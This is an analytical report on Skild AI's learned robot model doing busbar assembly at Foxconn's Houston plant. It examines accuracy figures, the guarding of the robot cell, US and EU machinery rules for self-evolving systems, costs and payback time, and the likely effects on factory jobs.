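| Neuromeka's station | Fitting and soldering motor cables | 99.4% of 324 operations | Five-hour run | Neuromeka |
| Skild's S1 | Busbar job in Houston, apparently | 98.9%, unit unknown | Not given | Skild |
| Robot in Nvidia's tests | Busbar and 16 screws | Over 95% | 160 seconds | Nvidia |
| Robot in Nvidia's tests | Plugging in connectors | 90–95% | 40 seconds a cable | Nvidia |
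| Generalist's GEN-1.5, after further training | Ten short tasks | 83% | Not compared | Generalist AI |
| Physical Intelligence's π0.7 | Folding shirts with an arm new to the task | 80% | Not compared | Physical Intelligence |

The last two rows are research tests of how well a model handles something new, with little or no training for the job. They don't measure what either company could achieve after months of work at one factory. The three best results all come from narrow jobs with job-specific preparation, which fits Skild's remark about the last 5 percent.

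Relative improvements are even harder to use. Koetsier (2026), in *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*, describes a sixfold rise in the rate at which robots from Figure, an American maker of humanoids, succeeded at household chores. The original rate must have been below 17 percent, since a success rate can't exceed 100 percent, but the new rate could be 30 percent or 90 percent.

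Outside researchers have tested some of Skild's competitors, with poor results. For example, π0.5 succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts at tightening a screw, and LAP-3B failed all 20 of its attempts on the OpenYAM arm. These researchers were promoting their own methods, so they weren't neutral, and a team unfamiliar with a model may not get the best out of it. Their samples were also small, so 9 successes in 20 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 23 to 68 percent. A factory could reduce bias by using the Toyota Research Institute's method of blind, randomised trials to compare Skild's model with a rival on the same bench.

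Foxconn cares most about how the robots compare with the people who do the job now. The figures in ServerNews's account don't show that robots make fewer mistakes than workers, because they compare the robots only with their targets. Focus Taiwan's report that Nvidia and Foxconn had improved the success rates of critical GB300 assembly steps by using robots could suggest that they do. Bell estimated that early Blackwell trays had about a 20 percent chance of being entirely right the first time, so the human baseline was far from perfect, but that estimate covers a whole tray, cables included. A person fitting a single busbar would do much better, and at 95 percent the robot may well be worse.

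Foxconn has another benchmark in its own factories. At Foxconn's technology day on 30 October, Nvidia's Dion Harris said that Foxconn had fully automated the assembly of the Vera Rubin compute tray, according to Newtalk's *輝達：與鴻海密切合作 逾10廠投入打造Vera Rubin* (2026). Harris credited Nvidia's modular design with helping to make this possible. Bell had given the whole tray, not just one busbar, a 95 percent chance of being right the first time. If the automated line does at least as well, a learned robot that fails on one busbar in twenty will compare poorly, and even 98.9 percent will be hard to sell for any product that Nvidia can redesign to suit simpler machines.

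## Who answers for safety when a learned model moves the arm?

The company that builds the robot station and the factory that runs it bear most of the responsibility for safety. Safety engineers normally assume that the program moving an arm can go wrong, so they protect people with separate equipment. They can do the same when the program is a neural network. Responsibility is harder to assign for a new task, because a worker can give S1 a job that nobody considered when building the station.

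### What protects people from a robot arm

Engineers begin with a risk assessment of the whole cell, which includes the arm, its tool, the parts and the space around them. For each hazard, they estimate how badly it could hurt someone and how likely that is. They remove the hazards they can, guard against the others, and warn people about any risk that remains. Approving the arm alone would not be enough, because the same arm is far more dangerous with a screwdriver than with a soft gripper.

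The simplest guard is a fence with a switch on the gate that stops the robot when someone opens it. Where people often need access, a laser scanner that watches the floor can do the same job, but it must detect a person early enough for the arm to stop before they reach it. If the arm takes half a second to stop and a person approaches at 1.6 metres a second, the walking speed engineers usually assume, the person covers 80 centimetres before the arm is still. The scanned zone must therefore extend at least that far beyond the robot's reach, with an extra margin for an outstretched hand.

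Some arms, including Universal Robots' cobots, can work without a fence if their speed, force and position stay within limits. The safety-rated versions of these limits run separately from the task program. Typically, two independent channels check the joints, and either can cut power to the motors if a reading is too high or the channels disagree. For performance level d, a common safety rating, the manufacturer has to show that the chance of a dangerous failure is below one in a million per hour.

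A learned policy replaces the task program. If it commands a movement that is too fast, the safety controller stops the arm, just as it would after a programmer's mistake. Nobody has to understand the network for this to work, which is the best reason to think such models can be used safely in factories.

### What the limits don't catch

The safety controller monitors the arm's movement but usually has no information about what the arm is holding or why. A policy can therefore cause several kinds of harm without exceeding a limit.

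The learned model can open the gripper too early and drop the busbar. A stop can also cause a drop if the gripper needs power to hold on. The 2025 edition of the main robot safety standard adds a "normal stop". According to IBF Solutions, a consultancy on machinery rules, the robot should carry out this stop without unintentionally releasing its load. The normal stop does not prevent the model from opening the gripper too early.

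The policy can also ruin the product. A force of 50 newtons might destroy a chip but would do no harm if spread across a person's palm. Safety limits exist to protect people, so Foxconn would need other checks to protect its trays.

A pointed tool is worse. A screwdriver tip measuring 2 by 2 millimetres, pressed with a force of 50 newtons, produces a pressure of 12.5 newtons per square millimetre. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for collaborative robots, limits force on the hand to about 140 newtons and pressure to 2 to 3 newtons per square millimetre. The arm would be well within the force limit but at more than four times the pressure limit.

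An engineer can check a conventional program's path in advance and make sure the tool never points outwards at head height. Nobody can list every path a learned policy might take, so the risk assessor has to assume the tool could point anywhere in the permitted space. The remedy may be a lower speed, a cover for the tool or a fence.

A fence protects workers from most of these hazards until the robot fails and someone has to go in. That could happen dozens of times a day under the worse reading of Gupta's accuracy figure. The gate switch stops the arm each time, but workers who are behind schedule have a reason to bypass it. Fewer failures would therefore make the station safer as well as more productive.

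### Is the model safe because it applies low forces?

In a July 2025 release, Skild AI said the Skild Brain was "safe around humans" because its models are "trained to apply low forces". It gave no force measurements and cited no test or safety standard.

Training like LocoFormer's, which penalised high torque, could well make an arm gentler, and a gentler arm should cause fewer bruises and break fewer parts. But such a penalty lowers the force the robot usually applies without setting a maximum. A robot that makes 999 contacts at 10 newtons and one at 500 still averages only about 10.5 newtons. A steeper penalty for large forces would make such a blow rarer but wouldn't rule it out.

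The force of a collision also depends on speed more than on how hard the policy means to push. Suppose an arm with a moving mass $m$ of 10 kilograms strikes a hand resting on the tray at a speed $v$ of one metre a second. If the hand gives by one millimetre for every 75 newtons, its stiffness $k$ is 75,000 newtons per metre. Leaving out the push of the motors, the peak force is

$$F=v\sqrt{km}$$

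or about 870 newtons, several times what ISO/TS 15066 allows. It arrives 18 thousandths of a second after contact. LocoFormer chooses an action every 20 thousandths of a second, so a policy running at that rate might not react until the worst was over. Cutting the speed to a quarter cuts the force to a quarter, which is why engineers put a hard limit on speed.

A safety-rated function also needs evidence about rare failures. By the rule of three, it would take about three million hours of operation without a dangerous failure to show from experience alone that such failures happen less than once in a million hours. A hundred arms running day and night would need almost three and a half years, and Skild would have a new version of the model long before then. Manufacturers of ordinary safety circuits avoid this wait by using two channels and calculating from the known failure rates of simple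 parts. No equally established method exists for a large neural network.

Skild could quite easily support a modest version of its claim by having the robot strike an instrumented dummy hand thousands of times, including with a camera blocked or a sensor failing, and publishing the highest forces as well as the average. To show that people can work beside the robot with no other protection, it would need a force limit that holds whatever the model does. ANSI, the American standards institute, says the new edition of the robot standard adds a test of the maximum force of each arm on "Class I" robots, one of the edition's two classes. A maximum force for the arm would be much better evidence than the way the model usually moves it.

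### The rules in Houston

The main international standard for factory robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers. The scope of ISO's *Robotics* (2025) describes the robot as "an incomplete machine", because an arm can't do a job until somebody gives it a tool and a place to work. Part 2 covers the finished application and the cell around it and emphasizes risk assessment, according to The Robot Report. The new edition also now includes the requirements for collaborative robots from ISO/TS 15066. IDEC, which sells safety switches, reports that the list of significant hazards has grown from three pages to eight, and that a new section covers assessing contact between moving parts and operators.

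The American counterpart is R15.06. Intertek, a testing and certification company, wrote that the 2025 edition would adopt both parts of ISO 10218 in a single document with no national deviations. A cell designed for one standard should therefore satisfy the other.

The legal duty in Houston comes from the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, not from these standards. The act requires each employer to keep its workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the act, has no regulation specifically for robots, but its general rules on guarding machines and cutting off their power during servicing also cover robots. The standards still matter because an employer would struggle to argue that a hazard described in a published standard was unrecognised.

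Foxconn owes this duty to its own workers and can't transfer it to Skild by contract. Skild owes the same duty to any of its engineers who work at the station.

Skild's and Nvidia's accounts of the Houston work cover accuracy, speed and training but include no safety assessment of the cell. Factories usually keep these assessments private, so the omission isn't evidence that Foxconn skipped one. But outsiders can't tell whether the arms work behind a fence or what would happen if someone reached in.

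### Europe's new machinery law

European law would cover an arm that ABB or Universal Robots sold in Europe with Skild's model inside, though it doesn't cover a factory in Texas. Popa noted in September that Skild had not said whether it sells in Europe. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. The regulation has special requirements for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that are designed to work with some autonomy.

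The control system of such a machine must not let it act beyond its "defined task and movement space", and people must be able to correct the machine at all times. Where relevant, the machine must also communicate to operators what it is going to do and why, which could be difficult for a model that turns camera images directly into movements. No machine, whether or not it learns, may drop or eject a piece it is holding. In Europe, a policy that drops a busbar therefore creates a legal problem even if the arm never exceeded a safety limit.

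The strictest procedure applies to a much narrower group. An independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine self-evolving systems that use machine learning to ensure safety functions. Popa's claim that all machinery with self-evolving behaviour needs this examination goes further than the legal text. When such a system is built into a machine, notified bodies assess that system but not the rest of the machine, according to European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs) related to Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026).

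In Europe, an arm behind a proper fence wouldn't need a notified body merely because a learned policy moves it. But if people's safety depended on the low force Skild claims for its policy, the policy would be performing a safety function, and the strict procedure could apply.

### Late changes to the law

Manufacturers tried to delay parts of the regulation. The joint industry paper *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity and AI-related provisions* (September 2025) warned that authorities might interpret the new requirements differently. The request has not changed the starting date. In April 2026 the European Commission foresaw no delay to the cybersecurity provisions, according to the minutes of its *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). On 5 October, Cyprus's labour inspectorate was still announcing a January start, according to Cyprus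 News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026). The inspectorate gave the date as 14 January, but an official correction had already moved it to 20 January.

Until July 2026, a machine with a high-risk AI system was due to come under the detailed requirements of both the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, took machinery out of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must instead write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French body that follows workplace risks, says in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change reorganises the obligations rather than removing them, and that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes.

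For up to a year and a half, manufacturers will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's general requirements without the detailed ones for AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that they must still assess risks, using current technical standards and considering the state of science and technology.

The July law also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. The law's preamble excludes AI systems intended solely for purposes such as automation or convenience, which seems to describe the Skild Brain. But the definition still includes any component whose failure endangers people, and a policy controlling an arm that swings a metal bar next to a worker could fit that definition.

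### A new video with the same weights

Suppose a European factory uses an arm running S1 to fit busbars. An operator shows it a video of a different job, and the arm does the new job without any change to the model's weights. The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", so it's unclear whether this counts.

Intertek (2025) reads it broadly, arguing that it covers even a model whose weights no longer change, because the model's behaviour was learned and can be hard to predict. By that standard, nearly every neural network in a machine would count. Intertek sells safety assessments and would gain business if regulators agreed.

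Under the narrower reading, only a system that keeps learning after delivery counts. IoT M2M Council's *EU Agrees Embedded Tech Regulatory Changes* gives the example of an algorithm that "continuously updates". The preamble to the European Union's regulation gives this reading some support because it exempts "software incapable of learning or evolving" from third-party assessment if the software is programmed only to perform certain automated functions.

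S1 doesn't fit that exemption well, because the factory can give it a new video at any time. It makes no difference to a person standing beside the arm whether the weights or the video has changed. The preamble also describes the machines that prompted the law as able to "learn to perform new actions". S1 probably counts as partially self-evolving when customers can give it new videos, while a policy fixed to one job probably does not.

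The Commission may decide otherwise. IBF Solutions reports that the official guide to the regulation is due in the last quarter of 2026 and that draft chapters dated 18 October could still change. The guide won't be binding, so the courts would make the final decision.

### Does the new task need a new risk assessment?

Under the European Union's rules, whoever makes a "substantial modification" to a machine after delivery takes on the manufacturer's duties and has to assess the affected machinery again. A change is a substantial modification if the manufacturer did not foresee it, it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and it then requires certain new protective measures. These include guards or protective devices that mean changing the safety control system.

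If the video shows the same screwdriver working on a slightly different tray, the hazards are much the same and a new legal assessment probably isn't required. If it shows the arm cutting cable ties with a blade in an unfenced cell, the blade is a new hazard, and adding a scanner wired into the safety controller could then make the change a substantial modification. If the blade is behind an adequate fence, the existing protection might be enough.

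The test of what the manufacturer foresaw is awkward for a product like S1. A company that advertises a robot able to learn new tasks from a video can hardly say it didn't foresee new tasks. Under the preamble, the original risk assessment should cover foreseen software changes and the intended evolution of a machine's behaviour, but nobody can assess every task that a person might film.

The practical solution is to define the permitted work narrowly, for instance as fastening metal parts of up to one kilogram with the supplied screwdriver inside a specified fenced area. The regulation also requires manufacturers to prevent operators from changing settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard. A video prompt is arguably such a setting, so a system that accepted videos from anyone on the factory floor would be hard to defend. Requiring an engineer's approval would make it much easier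 to defend.

American law leads to a similar result for a different reason. Foxconn's duty to its workers doesn't depend on whether the model's weights changed, so the company would have to consider the hazards of the new job before starting it. Somebody has to check the tool, the parts and the arm's reach, which could easily take longer than the 11 minutes Skild advertises for teaching S1 a task.

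### Who is responsible?

European law gives most of the responsibility to the "manufacturer", which may not be the company whose name is on the arm. An integrator is a company that combines an arm, tools and guards into a working station.

| Party | Usual responsibility in Europe | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier, such as Skild | Mostly set by contract | Selling a complete robot under its own name, or selling the model separately as a safety component |
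| Robot maker, such as ABB | The arm, its safety functions and its assembly instructions | Selling a complete station ready for a job |
| Integrator | Risk assessment and legal declaration for the finished station | Normally has the main responsibility already |
| Factory | Following the instructions and protecting its workers | Building a station for its own use, or substantially modifying one |

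If an operator shows S1 a video of work outside the station's permitted limits, the factory answers for it first. If the task was within those limits but the fence was too low, the integrator's assessment was probably at fault. If the speed limit failed to stop the arm, the robot maker may be responsible.

Responsibility is hardest to assign when every safety function worked, the task was permitted, and the model still moved the arm in a strange way that hurt someone. The Machinery Regulation places few direct duties on a company that supplies only the task software. The integrator would have to explain why its assessment relied on the model operating safely, and might then try to recover the cost from Skild under their contract. Skild's position would be different for the warehouse robots it acquired from Zebra, because it can be both the robot maker and the model supplier.

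As the employer in Houston, Foxconn has a duty to keep its workers safe, whatever the contracts say. Public accounts of the station don't name an integrator, so it is unclear who would have to approve a new video before the arms acted on it.

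## What would it change about the cost of automation and about factory jobs?

A model like Skild's could make it much cheaper to adapt a robot station to a new product, but it adds a software fee and the cost of handling its failures. Whether the total cost falls depends on how often the product changes and on Skild's prices, which are not public. The effect on jobs is harder to predict, because earlier robots reduced employment in some places and raised it in others.

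### What an automated station costs

The robot arm is only part of the cost. A station also needs tools, fixtures, feeders and a fence, and engineers have to fit them together, program them and test the result. Once the station is running, the factory pays for maintenance and loses output whenever the station stops. When the factory introduces a new product, it has to pay for some of the engineering again.

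| Cost | What a learned model could save | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Arms | Less accurate arms might do for undemanding work | Cameras and a computer to run the model |
| Tools and fixtures | Simpler fixtures, if the model copes with misplaced parts | Possibly force sensors |
| Integration | Very little, since the fence and risk assessment remain | Connecting the model to the robot's controller |
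| Programming | Most of the waypoints and recovery routines | Recording data, checking it and training on it |
| Downtime | Stops that a fixed program can't recover from | Failures that nobody at the factory can diagnose |
| Changes of product | Part of the new fixture and most of the new program | New data and a new round of tests |
| Software | Nothing | A fee to the model's supplier |

The data may be cheap. If three hours of recording is enough for the busbar job, an operator paid $50 an hour would cost $150. At Skild's ratio of three dollars of quality control for every dollar of collection, the total would be $600. Testing would cost more, because it would take at least 27 hours of runs without a failure to support a claim that the robot meets Nvidia's 99.5 percent target, and Foxconn would have reason to repeat the test for each new tray.

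Skild's fee is the main unknown. The company has raised over $2 billion, according to Crow, and its investors will want that back. If Skild charged $10,000 a year per robot, it would need fees from 200,000 robots for one year, or 20,000 for ten years, just to take in $2 billion in revenue.

### Nvidia's comparison of $15,000 with $250,000

In its case study on Skild, NVIDIA contrasts successful deployments on systems costing $4,000 to $15,000 with "conventionally customized systems costing $250,000+". It also claims a tenfold reduction in total cost of ownership, which normally means everything a buyer spends on a machine over its life.

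The two prices cover different things. Later in the case study, Nvidia calls the cheap systems "robots", and their price seems to cover little more than the machine. The price of a customized system normally also includes the fixtures, safety equipment and engineering for a particular job. A robot running the Skild Brain would still need most of those in a factory.

The tenfold claim doesn't follow from the two prices, either. A tenth of $250,000 is $25,000, so after buying the robot, a factory would have $10,000 to $21,000 left for tools, installation, software, repairs and electricity over the robot's life. That might be enough for a small machine that carries things around, but it is very hard to believe it would be enough for two arms driving screws into a Blackwell tray.

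The tasks also differ. The case study describes humanoids walking through Pittsburgh and robots tidying a desk or putting AirPods in their cases. It doesn't show a cheap robot matching a $250,000 station's speed and accuracy on the same work. A model that corrects its movements by camera could plausibly tolerate a less accurate arm, but Nvidia gives no basis for the size of the saving.

### A payback example

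All the inputs below are invented. They describe a station that builds 300 trays a day over two shifts and takes over the work of two people who each cost the factory $60,000 a year. The conventional station costs $250,000 in total, to match Nvidia's figure.

| Invented input | Conventional station | Station with a learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment that survives a product change | $120,000 | $140,000 |
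| Fixtures, programming or data, and tests for one tray design | $130,000 | $40,000 |
| Wages saved each year | $120,000 | $120,000 |
| Maintenance and fixing failures each year | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Software fee each year | None | $30,000 |
| Saving each year after running costs | $110,000 | $60,000 |

Let $H$ be the cost of the lasting equipment, $C$ the cost of preparing for one design, and $S$ the yearly saving after running costs. If the tray never changes, the factory gets its money back after

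$$n=\frac{H+C}{S}$$

years. That is 2.3 years for the conventional station and 3 years for the learned one. If the design changes every year, the factory pays $C$ every year as well, and the payback time becomes

$$n=\frac{H}{S-C}$$

The conventional station now never pays for itself, because each new design costs $130,000 and a year's work saves only $110,000. The learned station pays for itself after seven years. On these inputs, the learned station saves more per year only when a design lasts less than about 1.8 years.

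Small changes to the inputs greatly change the seven-year payback time. With no software fee, it is just under three years, and with a fee of $50,000 the station never pays for itself. Reliability matters just as much. The example allows $20,000 a year for workers' time spent on failures. If S1's 98.9 percent counts single operations, a worker would have to rescue about 57 trays a day. At five minutes each, those rescues would cost about $36,000 a year and increase the payback time to 35 years. If it counts whole assemblies, there would be three rescues a day, and the station would pay for itself in a little under four years.

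Low volume is part of Nvidia's case for using adaptable robots on test trays, but it also limits how much Skild's model can save. A station that builds a fifth as many trays saves only a fifth of the wages, or $24,000, which is less than the software fee alone. The arms would have to do other jobs for the rest of the week. The ability to do so is probably the best economic argument for a general model, but it depends on switching quickly between jobs, which Skild has not yet shown in a factory.

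Delays and damaged parts may concern Foxconn more than wages. In The Next Web's *Nvidia supplier Wistron opens $700m Texas factory to build Grace Blackwell superchips*, Huang puts the price of one GB300 system at $4 million. At 8 percent interest, delivering it a day late costs almost $900, more than three times the daily cost of one worker in the example. A robot that prevented delays could therefore be worth buying even if it saved no labour. However, the loss from ruining a single expensive tray could cancel out a year's savings.

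### Does half a trillion dollars of production require robots?

Talla argued to Sriram that Nvidia's planned $500 billion of American production requires more autonomous factories. Sriram also reports that industry executives expect large-scale reshoring of advanced manufacturing to depend heavily on automation. Labour costs more in the United States than in most of the countries that now do this work, and manufacturers say they struggle to hire.

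The $500 billion is the value of what the factories will make, not the cost of building them. By comparison, eight Taiwanese manufacturers have disclosed US$2.9 billion in Texas factory deals and plans since January 2024 (Wang, 2026, *Taiwan tech firms' Texas factory commitments total US$2.9 billion*). That is nearly half of what they have committed to American sites, so their national total is about $6 billion.

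A rough calculation suggests that tray assembly doesn't need many people even at Nvidia's planned scale. If the whole $500 billion went on racks at $4 million each, it would buy 125,000 racks, which would hold 2.25 million compute trays at 18 per rack. At two and a half hours a tray, the middle of Bell's range for Blackwell, assembly would take about 700 full-time employees over four years. Repairs might double that, and the figure leaves out making boards, putting racks together and testing them. Foxconn alone already employs more people than that around Houston. At five minutes a tray, Bell's figure for Vera Rubin, assembling the same number of trays would take about two dozen people.

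Talla's argument is therefore weak if it is about finding enough people to assemble trays, but stronger if it is about speed, consistent quality or the price of American labour across the whole supply chain. *Foxconn targets 50% control of global AI server market* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Foxconn's manufacturing is fully booked through 2028.

### Staffing at the Houston plant

Nobody has published a headcount for the Nvidia plant. Only regional figures and forecasts are available, and some of them are partly or mainly about Apple.

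*Houston is Becoming the Training Ground for America's AI Workforce* (Schultz, 2026) reports that Foxconn had 2,000 employees in the Houston region in March 2026. MacTech (2025), relaying the Houston Chronicle, had given the same number the previous August. Either hiring had been slow or, more likely, the number is old and rounded.

The most commonly cited forecast is 600 new jobs from a $450 million investment. It comes from the Greater Houston Partnership, a chamber of commerce that says it helped bring Foxconn to the city. CommercialSearch's *Foxconn Buys 1 MSF Industrial Campus for $142M* links the forecast to a campus called Fairbanks Logistics Park. The Real Deal reports that a Foxconn affiliate bought buildings on Fairbanks North Houston Road, also for $142 million, and leased them to Q-Edge, the Foxconn subsidiary that makes Apple's servers. Many of the 600 jobs may therefore be unrelated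 to Nvidia. The Chronicle couldn't establish whether the forecast covered work for both Apple and Nvidia, and Foxconn said it was still working out exact numbers.

The forecast also appears to come from a formula, because it works out to exactly $750,000 per job, the same as the Greater Houston Partnership's forecast of 300 jobs from $225 million for an earlier Foxconn expansion. Investment per job varies widely at other plants. *Houston Leads U.S. Manufacturing Reshoring With Taiwanese Investments Surge* (Schultz, 2025) reports that Inventec's Houston project is expected to create more than 2,300 jobs from about $250 million, or roughly $109,000 each. Wistron's Fort Worth plant comes to $700,000 per job if it reaches its target of 1,000 jobs by the end of 2026, though the 500 reported in July included construction workers and plumbers.

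Foxconn seems to want more people. It has talked to two local colleges about recruiting and training workers for jobs such as server cabling and testing. Its chief product officer, Jerry Hsiao, complained to the Chronicle that other companies "just steal the talent from us" after Foxconn trains it. Local solar manufacturers also have trouble finding qualified candidates, according to ABC13 Houston's *Advanced manufacturing is expanding in Houston* (2026). This shortage makes layoffs at the Nvidia plant less likely in the near term, since Foxconn could move a worker from the busbar bench to another job. But training workers for cabling is risky, because Nvidia has designed nearly all the cabling out of the Vera Rubin tray.

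### Do the robots replace workers or assist them?

Skild's robot does the whole of the busbar job, which Skild introduced as one that people do now, so it replaces a person's labour at that bench. But Gupta told Crow's audience in Pittsburgh that Skild is building technology to augment human work, not replace it, and NVIDIA writes that the robotics systems in Houston "will assist factory workers".

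"Augment" can still be true of the factory as a whole. If the robot fastens busbars, the worker moves to testing, and the line produces more trays, nobody loses a job. It is less true if Foxconn hires fewer people next year than it would have otherwise. The robot is also easier to sell if it saves wages, because otherwise extra output or better quality has to cover the station's whole cost.

People may keep some of this work for a long time. Fortune (2025), reporting on Foxconn's cooperation with Alphabet's robot software company Intrinsic, noted that human labour is often still the better option for manufacturers that need flexibility. Skild is trying to remove that advantage, and if it succeeds, its robots would move into jobs that conventional robots don't do.

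### What earlier robots did to employment

In the best-known American study, published in 2020, the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo compared commuting zones, areas where people both live and work, from 1990 to 2007. They estimated each zone's exposure to robots from its mix of industries and the spread of robots in each industry, so a zone full of car factories would count as highly exposed. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent, as *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) reports.

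If 60 percent of people have jobs, one robot per thousand workers is 0.6 robots per thousand people. A fall of 0.2 percentage points in that share is two jobs per thousand people, so each robot is associated with a loss of about 3.3 jobs.

Studies of other countries have found different effects. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) summarises two of them. In Germany, each additional robot displaced about two manufacturing jobs, but total local employment didn't fall because service jobs grew. Young people can still lose out, because fewer factory jobs are open to them even when existing workers keep theirs. In Japan, Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito used changes in robot prices and found that cheaper robots increased both robot use and employment, as factories became more productive, expanded and hired.

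Studies of individual firms can easily make robots look better for jobs than they are. According to *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), firms in France and Spain that adopted robots grew at their competitors' expense, so a researcher who looked only at the adopters would see hiring and miss the losses elsewhere. The same paper cites 2026 work by Di Giacomo and Lerch on people who leave employment after robots spread in their area, some of whom later receive disability benefits. Total applications for those benefits can still fall, so a good regional average may hide serious harm to particular workers.

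The newest research, *How exposed is work to robotics?* (2026), scores each occupation's exposure in standard deviations from the average. The lowest-paid group scores 0.23 and the highest-paid −0.65. The difference by education is larger, from 0.85 for jobs that require the least schooling to −1.22 for those that require the most. These scores suggest that people with fewer alternatives would bear more of the risk, though they don't forecast job losses.

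Nearly all the evidence on employment concerns conventional robots. A robot that can switch tasks quickly might displace more people because it can do more kinds of work. It might also help keep factories in Texas that would otherwise have gone abroad. Both effects could happen at once, and the estimates for conventional robots don't show which would be larger.

### Why one station is not enough evidence

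The American estimate is an average over whole local economies and includes effects such as lost spending in shops, so it shouldn't be used to conclude that a pair of robot arms in Houston will eliminate about seven jobs. It would be just as misleading to use the Japanese result to predict that Foxconn will hire more people because it installed the arms.

The station's effect would be hard to detect among much larger changes. Fastening the busbar takes perhaps two minutes on a tray that takes hours to assemble, so Nvidia's redesign for Vera Rubin removed far more manual work per tray than this robot could. Foxconn is also expanding the region's plants, and total employment there could rise even if every robot displaced a worker.

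A useful study would track staffing, hours and wages at many plants before and after they installed such robots, and over the same period at similar plants without them and at the adopters' competitors. Foxconn may eventually provide part of that comparison. ServerNews reports that the company hopes to extend its humanoid robots from Houston to other sites in Texas, Wisconsin and California. If the sites get them at different times, researchers could compare plants that have the robots with plants still waiting for them.
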